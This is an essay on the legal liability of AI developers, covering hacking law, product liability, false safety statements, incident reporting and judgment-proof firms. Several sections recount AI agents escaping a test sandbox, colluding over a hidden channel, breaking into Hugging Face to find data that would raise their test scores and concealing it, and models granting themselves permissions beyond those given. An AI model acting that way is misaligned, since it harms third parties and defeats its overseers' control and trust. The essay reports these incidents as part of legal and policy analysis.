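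Developers' public statements may influence whether judges think ordinary care is enough. A low risk rating suggests it is, while an executive's warning that AI could escape human control suggests it isn't. Senator Josh Hawley has complained that companies describe their products as potentially out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

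### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and placed them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only link to the outside was third-party software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that on 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in less than two days.

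According to a later complaint, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, about 1,200 agents had been communicating through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were looking for data that would improve their test scores. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that they also tried to hide their activity. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified OpenAI's models as the source.

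OpenAI had wrongly judged that the models were safe to run in that sandbox. Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI, and could argue that a reasonable company would not have run such capable models with weakened safeguards and a path to the internet. But a court might reject a negligence claim because the main loss, the cost of responding, was purely economic. Hacking statutes avoid that problem. California's lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether intruders altered it, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for their losses.

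These laws depend on what the hacker knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. Cohen and colleagues think a claimant could rely on a provision of the federal act that covers reckless damage. But the wording they quote requires that a person "intentionally accesses" the computer, and only the resulting damage can be reckless. They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and government computers in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, though not to damage them, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox.

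Treating AI agents like employees doesn't solve the problem either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if the employee has committed a tort. Existing law doesn't treat software as capable of committing one.

How a developer explains an accident may therefore matter in court. OpenAI attributed its incident to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", in a statement Dickinson Wright quotes. A commentary in Lawfare pointed out that this account described neither negligence nor a badly configured sandbox. Anthropic, which soon afterwards disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, blamed a "misconfiguration", which sounds like human error, the usual basis of a negligence claim.

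A California law signed in 2025, AB 316, stops developers from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own. They can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable, as Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation* notes. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, and who approved it, before they reduce any safeguards, because the record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This gives developers a reason to carry out safety assessments, but also to write them in a way that would help defend them in court.

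Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses. If it needed 40 people for six weeks at $5,000 a week each, and spent $2 million on outside investigators and new equipment, its bill would be $3.2 million. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small beside the $2 billion gain from release in the earlier example. The table compares the possible claims.

| Claimant | Legal basis | Main difficulty | Rough amount |
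|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking statutes or negligence | Intent, or purely economic loss | $3 million to $30 million, on the assumptions above |
| Users of Hugging Face | Negligence | Proving that the intrusion harmed them | Little, unless someone misuses their data |
| A campaign group | California's unfair competition law | Showing that it lost money itself | Nothing, since it seeks only a court order |
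| The state of Florida | Consumer protection law | Connecting the intrusion to harm to consumers in Florida | Mainly a court order |

Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release full records of what the models did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence research, instead of suing. Hugging Face probably couldn't have won nearly as much in court, but OpenAI has no legal duty to agree.

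Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a campaign group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing others to do so. LASST didn't own the computers, so it has to base its claim on the staff and money it diverted to dealing with the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

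Florida's attorney general had made a similar request a day earlier, in an existing suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Such an order could cost the company far more than any award to Hugging Face.

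OpenAI itself called the intrusion the most severe of its kind that it had identified, according to Dickinson Wright. Its agents had escaped a test environment, coordinated an attack and concealed what they were doing. Yet ordinary damages depend on what the victim lost, so OpenAI would owe little for a serious failure of control that happened to hit a company able to contain it. (Some reformers want punitive damages for near misses for this reason.)

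Some victims may never learn that they have a claim. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed, and Anthropic found the intrusions only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists other incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face break-in, including Google's admission that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

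The incident was still expensive for OpenAI. Altman slowed the company's development, and OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Those delays probably cost it more than Hugging Face could have recovered. But OpenAI chose them while under intense political pressure, and a developer that kept such an incident secret might have avoided them.

### The chatbot suits

Families who blame chatbots for deaths have made more progress in court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

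That distinction has influenced later cases. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits in California alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to suicide or into severe delusions. Creative Collaboration counted more than 20 pending suits by June 2026. That month, Schonander and MacCarthy wrote that defamation and wrongful death cases against AI companies were under way and that one had been settled. Neither a ruling that a case may go ahead nor a settlement establishes that the chatbot caused the death, so it remains unclear how often families would win at trial.

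On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman is suing xAI because its chatbot altered photographs of her into sexual images. She doesn't name the users who asked for the images, and most of her claims are ordinary product claims (Barnes & Thornburg, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026). If she wins, developers will find it harder to blame their users.

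These cases avoid several of the obstacles in the hospital example. The suicide suits involve a physical injury and an identifiable victim, the family knows which product was involved, and there is usually a written record of what the chatbot produced. The developer can still dispute causation by arguing that the person would have died anyway. Developers therefore have some financial reason to avoid false claims about how safe chatbots are for ordinary users, but less reason to avoid false ratings of how much a model would help a terrorist, because nearly all the obstacles apply there.

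### Changes in the law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make some claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Claimants can seek compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

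A European family with a claim like Garcia's would benefit from most of these rules, but a company in Hugging Face's position wouldn't, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. In most member states, developers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. They might well raise this defence after the first disaster of a new kind.

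In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have given them access to evidence and let courts presume a link between the fault and the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive still depend on each country's law.

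The US Congress has several AI liability proposals before it but has passed none. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a plaintiff alleging a defective design would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible.

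In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a broader draft, the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Claimants wouldn't have to prove that a safer design existed if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, and would repeal Section 230 after two years. These changes would remove several of the obstacles described above, but proving causation would remain an obstacle.

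Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act as draft legislation on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, Hugging Face would no longer have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. According to MeriTalk, the Act would make a company liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. OpenAI could still defend itself as a developer by arguing that its safeguards were reasonable, which a court would probably judge partly by what other developers do.

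## Legal penalties for false safety statements, and their effect on candour

Hugging Face may have a claim against OpenAI because OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Under ordinary tort law, nobody can sue over a false safety rating if the model never hurts anyone. But other laws penalise false statements themselves, and regulators and investors can use those laws before the model hurts anyone.

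Suppose a developer puts the risk of a disaster at 7% and has decided to release its system anyway. If it is liable only for harm, it expects to pay the same amount whether it publishes "7%" or "low". That liability might stop it from releasing a more dangerous system, but gives it little reason to describe this one accurately. A penalty for false statements would give it a reason. If the word "low" is worth $100 million in extra sales, and a regulator has a 25% chance of proving it false, any fine above $400 million makes the expected penalty larger than the gain.

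### California's rule on safety claims

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

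Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. This turns a company's own policy into a legal duty. It also gives the company a reason to write an undemanding policy, since each specific promise is another it could break.

SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The founder in the earlier example, who sincerely believed that a 20% risk was 4%, was acting in good faith, but he would still break the rule if nobody could reasonably have reached 4% from his evidence. The law can therefore penalise overconfidence as well as lying.

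However, a court can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Developers below the revenue threshold must obey the rule too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. In the example above, the developer's expected penalty would be $250,000 for a statement worth $100 million. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, but even $10 million would have been far too little to deter this developer.

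A case could still hurt a developer by exposing its internal documents. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Those employees are probably best placed to know when a published rating contradicts the evidence.

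Proving that a statement was misleading could be difficult. An Attorney General might argue that Anthropic's public statement about the pace of its research was misleading because it left out the doubts in the private version. Anthropic could reply that its central estimate supported the statement, that METR agreed the catastrophic risks had been low, and that faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. It would be even harder to prove that a developer had misled the public if it published only the word "low" instead of a number.

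Developers could also stop talking about catastrophic risk. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the rule rewards companies for avoiding any mention of it. The law partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, with the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. But it doesn't oblige executives to discuss the risks in interviews, and the state's emergency services office receives only a confidential summary of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

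### Consumers and investors

Federal consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that the FTC and the courts have applied this law to companies' public statements about their cybersecurity. It could plausibly also cover a developer's claims about its safeguards, but only if those claims matter to consumers' choices. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children clearly matters to them, but a false rating of how much a model would help a terrorist may not, because most customers would buy the model anyway.

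The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

Securities law can impose much larger costs once a developer sells shares to the public. A company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in the documents for its share offering, even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question the company's claims. For false statements elsewhere, such as in a system card, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

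Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares using a false safety claim, and the price falls 10% when the truth comes out. Investors could claim up to $5 billion. Even if they had a one-in-four chance of winning, the developer would expect to pay $1.25 billion, compared with $250,000 under SB 53.

A risk rating is an opinion, but it can still create legal liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in offering documents can mislead investors if the company doesn't believe it, or if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A developer that called a risk low without mentioning that its own testers disagreed could be liable under this rule, depending on how serious the disagreement was.

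Investors are already suing over claims about AI models in other businesses. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) describes *Dunn v. Upstart*, filed in April 2026, in which shareholders allege that a lender misled them about the performance of its AI model for assessing loans, and that managers knew the model was badly calibrated. The lender's shares had plunged when the model underperformed. The investors are suing over lost money, so they don't need to show that the model injured anyone.

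Anthropic's 2026 share offering suggests that securities law can make a developer more candid. Anthropic acknowledged in its updated prospectus, but not in the system card for Mythos 5.2, that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes the company's disclosure that its models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Anthropic also conceded that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

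Fear of lawsuits is probably one reason for these disclosures, though Anthropic had already published some of the same incidents. But that fear also encourages companies to list every danger, which makes it hard for investors to tell an alarming warning from a routine one. Anthropic's account of what its models had done is more informative than its general warning about control, which would be true of any developer. The warnings didn't put investors off, since the offering reportedly drew orders for several times the available shares.

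Damages under securities law also depend on how far the share price falls, not on how much harm the model could do, and they go to investors rather than to anyone the model endangered. If a developer understates the risk that its model will help cause a pandemic, and investors don't expect the developer ever to pay for the damage, the truth may barely move the share price.

### What happened when chief executives had to sign

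Lawmakers could go further and make executives personally responsible for a safety rating. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did this for company accounts, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of every public company must certify that, to their knowledge, its reports contain no material falsehood and its accounts fairly present its finances. They must also certify that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by the managers responsible for those controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if they did so wilfully.

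Companies' accounts seem to have become more cautious after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou, 2006) compared accounts from before and after the law and found that companies became less likely to use accounting estimates to raise reported profits, and quicker to report losses than gains.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that manipulation through accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell. But companies increasingly met their targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Their accounts then reported real transactions but still gave investors a flattering picture. An AI developer could respond to a similar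 law by choosing easier tests and reporting the results accurately.

Investors' reactions to the signatures were mixed. In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, 2007) found no clear effect on share prices. But *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Beverly Hirtle, 2006) examined the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that certification raised their share prices, with larger gains at banks whose finances were harder to assess from outside. Hirtle's result is more relevant to AI developers, which are also hard to assess, but it comes from a small group of companies in an unusual summer.

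None of this isolates the effect of a signature, because Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors and required checks on internal controls, and the scandals themselves had frightened companies and their accountants. Prosecutors found the certification rules hard to enforce. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under them. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in a vast accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after he blamed his subordinates.

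Safety ratings would be even harder to certify. Missing cash eventually exposes a false sales figure, but a year without a disaster doesn't show whether the risk was 1% or 10%. A chief executive could more usefully certify facts that someone can check, such as which tests the company ran, whether it gave its outside evaluators every unfavourable result, and whether any of its own experts disagreed with the rating.

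### Why companies avoid written findings

Laws that punish false statements can also discourage companies from looking for the truth, or at least from writing it down. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors to six people burned when their car's fuel tank caught fire. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which a company engineer estimated the cost of fatal fires at $2.40 per car. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

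In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether such documents provoke jurors. He gave jury-eligible adults descriptions of fatal car accidents. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, and placing a higher value on those lives could even increase the punitive damages. The cases were hypothetical and involved no lawyers or deliberation, so real juries might behave differently, but company lawyers have good reason to worry about these documents.

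Suppose a flaw in an AI agent has a 10% chance of causing $500 million in harm. If an engineer reported the flaw, the company would partly fix it, cutting the chance to 5%. But if the harm still happened, victims could use the report to prove that the company had known about the flaw, which would raise their chance of winning from 20% to 60%. Without the report, the company expects to pay 10% × 20% × $500 million, or $10 million. With it, the company expects to pay 5% × 60% × $500 million, or $15 million. A lawyer concerned only with damages would advise against the report, although it would halve the expected harm.

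Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods report this kind of advice in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks on companies, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often run the response to an attack, largely because a company can claim legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. That claim is stronger if the lawyer hires the investigators and the findings appear to serve a legal purpose.

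Interviewees described how this affects the technical work. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, and in some cases not to write a report at all. They also limited direct contact between investigators and the client's staff, and restricted who in the company could see the findings. Insurers struggled to learn how attacks had happened, which made it harder to work out which precautions were effective.

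A court ruling in 2020 had made lawyers more cautious. After hackers stole data on about 100 million customers of the bank Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to give claimants the investigators' report. The bank had sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it served business as well as legal purposes. Sharing the lessons of an attack more widely therefore weakens a company's argument for keeping them out of court.

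Interviews can't establish how often lawyers suppress findings, or how many later attacks a fuller report would have prevented. Some companies might also investigate less if they couldn't count on confidentiality. But an AI developer investigating an AI's escape from a sandbox would face much the same choice as a hacked company, and keeping the lessons to itself would do more harm to everyone else.

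Executives' insurance can add to the problem. Directors-and-officers insurance pays the legal costs and damages of executives who are sued over how they ran a company. In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that this insurance could give the voluntary White House Accord some force. He wrote in a social-media post, described in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that an insurer could in some circumstances deny cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the accord.

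An executive who could lose her insurance cover over faults reported to her has a strong reason to get them fixed, but also a reason to make sure that nobody reports them to her. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether she can influence what the safety team writes.

Statements to the insurer carry a similar risk. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), insurers now ask AI companies for evaluation results and model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and limits), and may treat the answers as guarantees and refuse a claim if they prove false. This penalises false answers without a regulator, but it also encourages companies to promise as little as possible.

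### Protected incident reports

Aviation has a partial remedy. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA. NASA runs the system because pilots distrusted an earlier version run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A separate law keeps the federal accident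 board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits, but victims can still sue using other evidence.

If claimants couldn't use the engineer's report on the flawed AI agent, the company would expect to pay 5% × 20% × $500 million, or $5 million, and would gain from having the report written. But if the law already required the report, keeping it out of court would mostly save the company money at the victims' expense. Such protection is therefore easier to justify for voluntary reports of near misses than for compulsory reports of actual harm, although it might make compulsory reports more detailed.

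Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. A report from one of hundreds of thousands of pilots reveals little about who wrote it, but readers could often guess which of half a dozen frontier developers had described a particular accident.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods recommend a compromise for investigations of cyberattacks. The law would protect an investigation whether or not a lawyer directed it, but companies would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. Companies would no longer need to have lawyers relay information between investigators and company engineers, and outsiders would get the basic facts. Choosing which facts to make public would be difficult, because those most useful to other developers may also be the most useful to claimants.

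SB 53 requires reports but offers little protection from liability. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But most kinds of critical incident involve actual death or injury. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit it. A reporting system that excluded such incidents would leave out the near misses from which developers could learn most.

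### The White House's position

AI companies often took weeks or months to reveal their agents' escapes, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) concludes that voluntary reports have been insufficient and calls for mandatory reporting, backed by the power to investigate serious incidents.

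In October the White House seemed to agree. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that includes Sacks, described reporting incidents and fixing their causes as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or punish companies that stayed silent, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The force's head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he was considering mandatory reporting.

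A month later, the force reportedly turned to incentives. At a meeting on 12 November, officials urged federal agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. An unnamed official gave this account to Bloomberg, and Shorouk News relayed it in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

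Other reports suggest that the relief was meant mainly for the victims of AI attacks. In the Reuters account that CNA carried, officials discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reporting standards for AI developers were a separate item. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The statement he quotes refers to organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently, which describes companies that were attacked much better than the developers of the AI used to attack them.

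On that reading, the policy would help the government learn about attacks but would do little to make developers more candid about their own failures. A bank's report might even expose an accident that a developer had kept quiet. Relief from regulators also wouldn't stop a victim from suing.

A 2015 law set a precedent by giving legal protection to businesses that exchange information about cyber threats, though it was due to expire in December 2026. According to AEI's *Is AI moving too quickly for cybersecurity?*, companies argue that they won't share details of vulnerabilities without protection from liability. They would benefit if lawmakers believed this, but the interviews on legal privilege suggest that it is at least partly true.

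Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes any broader exemption for AI developers. He told a House committee in September that holding developers responsible for what they create is the surest way to make AI safe, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He was responding to what he called the developers' request for a liability waiver. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed only a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Such a waiver need not reduce what a developer owes to the people it harms.

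The government could also rely less on what developers choose to report. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested having outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce compliance. Officials could then compare a published rating with the company's internal records. They would also need to interview staff and run their own tests, because a company that expects an inspection has one more reason not to put its doubts in writing.

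## When damages exceed what a developer can pay

The threat of damages can deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. In the earlier release calculation, a developer with $50 billion available to claimants would accept an 8% risk of disaster whether the damage was $100 billion or $1 trillion. The $50 billion was an assumption, and the real figure depends on what would remain of the company after the disaster and who else had a claim to it.

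### How a shortage of assets weakens liability

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of the problem. A man with $30,000 can lose no more than that, so he treats an accident that costs other people $100,000 like one that costs them $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

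A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes on activities that are too dangerous, and takes too little care over them. How much care it takes depends partly on the liability rule. Suppose a developer with $50 billion could cause $100 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $600 million would cut the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth its cost, because it reduces expected harm by $1 billion. But under strict liability it saves the developer only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the developer doesn't take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the harm occurs. The precaution then saves it 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, so the developer takes it.

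Shavell concludes that a lack of assets reduces precautions less under negligence than under strict liability. This assumes that courts know which precautions were reasonable. If the chance of proof is one in three, as in the earlier example of human review, this precaution would save the developer only about $333 million under negligence, less than under strict liability. Negligence also does little to stop a developer from releasing a system that is dangerous even with every reasonable precaution.

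A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance either. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. For this reason, Weil (2026) expects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers will leave the largest catastrophes uninsured unless the law requires cover.

One small effect works in the other direction. Precautions are cheaper for a company near insolvency, because it may be spending money that it would otherwise lose to claimants. Trout points out that this hardly matters for rare disasters, because the company will probably never face the claims.

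### What claimants could collect

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company whose product had just caused a disaster. OpenAI might therefore be unable to pay a $100 billion judgment, even though that is a small fraction of the reported valuation.

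The Californian electricity company PG&E shows how quickly this can happen. In November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Within about ten weeks its shares had lost more than 80% of their value. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Its accounts still showed more assets than debts, but it faced an estimated $30 billion in claims from this and earlier fires. A trust for the victims received assets nominally worth $13.5 billion, half of them PG&E shares. By 2024 the trust had paid victims about 70% of what it had decided they were owed.

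PG&E kept its power lines and customers who had no other supplier, whereas an AI developer's most valuable assets are its staff and its models. The staff could immediately join a competitor, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Much of the hardware may belong to a cloud company, and lenders who hold the rest as collateral are paid before accident victims. Suppliers with long contracts for computing power would compete with the victims for what remained.

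If damages bankrupt a developer, the court will normally sell its property, including its models, to the highest bidder. This is alarming if one of those models has just caused a catastrophe. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) worries that less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors could acquire a failed developer's assets and staff. A government might therefore prefer to keep the developer in business, even if victims collected less as a result.

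The lost market value still matters for deterrence, because the prospect of losing $1 trillion gives shareholders a reason to want the developer to be careful, even if none of that value reaches the victims. But shareholders would lose much of it without any lawsuit, as long as the public knew which company was responsible.

### Limited liability and subsidiaries

Claimants can't usually collect from a company's owners. Shareholders risk only the money they invested, so someone with a claim against Anthropic couldn't collect from Amazon or Google merely because they have invested in it. Trout considers xAI less likely than other start-ups to be judgment-proof, partly because Elon Musk backs it. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but claimants couldn't force him to pay unless he was personally at fault.

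The same rule protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. A large technology company could put its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can ignore the separation, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they usually require some abuse, such as mixing the two companies' money or using the subsidiary to commit fraud. A parent is also liable for its own wrongs, so it would have less protection if its managers personally ran the dangerous experiment.

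Companies have tried to use this separation even after claims arrived. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson, which faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, created a subsidiary to hold those liabilities and put it into bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy in 2023, only because the parent had promised the subsidiary so much money that it was not in financial distress. A subsidiary with less support from its parent might have had a stronger case for bankruptcy.

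Shavell suggests extending liability to anyone who has assets and can control the company that causes the harm. For AI, this would make a parent company's assets available to pay damages and give the parent a reason to supervise its laboratory. Extending liability to small investors would do less good, because they have no say in when a model is released.

### Whether today's developers are rich enough

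Trout asked in 2025 whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion judgment. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought it plausible that the start-ups couldn't. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money from investors, but it was hard to predict whether investors would pay for past harm or try to withdraw from the companies.

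The two companies have grown much larger since then. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion. A $20 billion bill would probably no longer ruin either company. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion, and BP survived because it could spread the payments over many years.

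So the leading developers can pay most of the claims discussed so far, including every plausible claim over the Hugging Face break-in. Trout, like Weil, had previously treated a lack of assets as the main thing distorting these developers' incentives, and he was surprised to conclude that it was not. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

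Friedman's larger comparisons are Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion. The table shows how much of such losses a developer could pay if either $50 billion or $280 billion were available to claimants. The second amount is what would remain of a $1.4 trillion company after it lost 80% of its value.

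| Harm | Share paid with $50 billion | Share paid with $280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | All | All |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 40% | All |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 28% |
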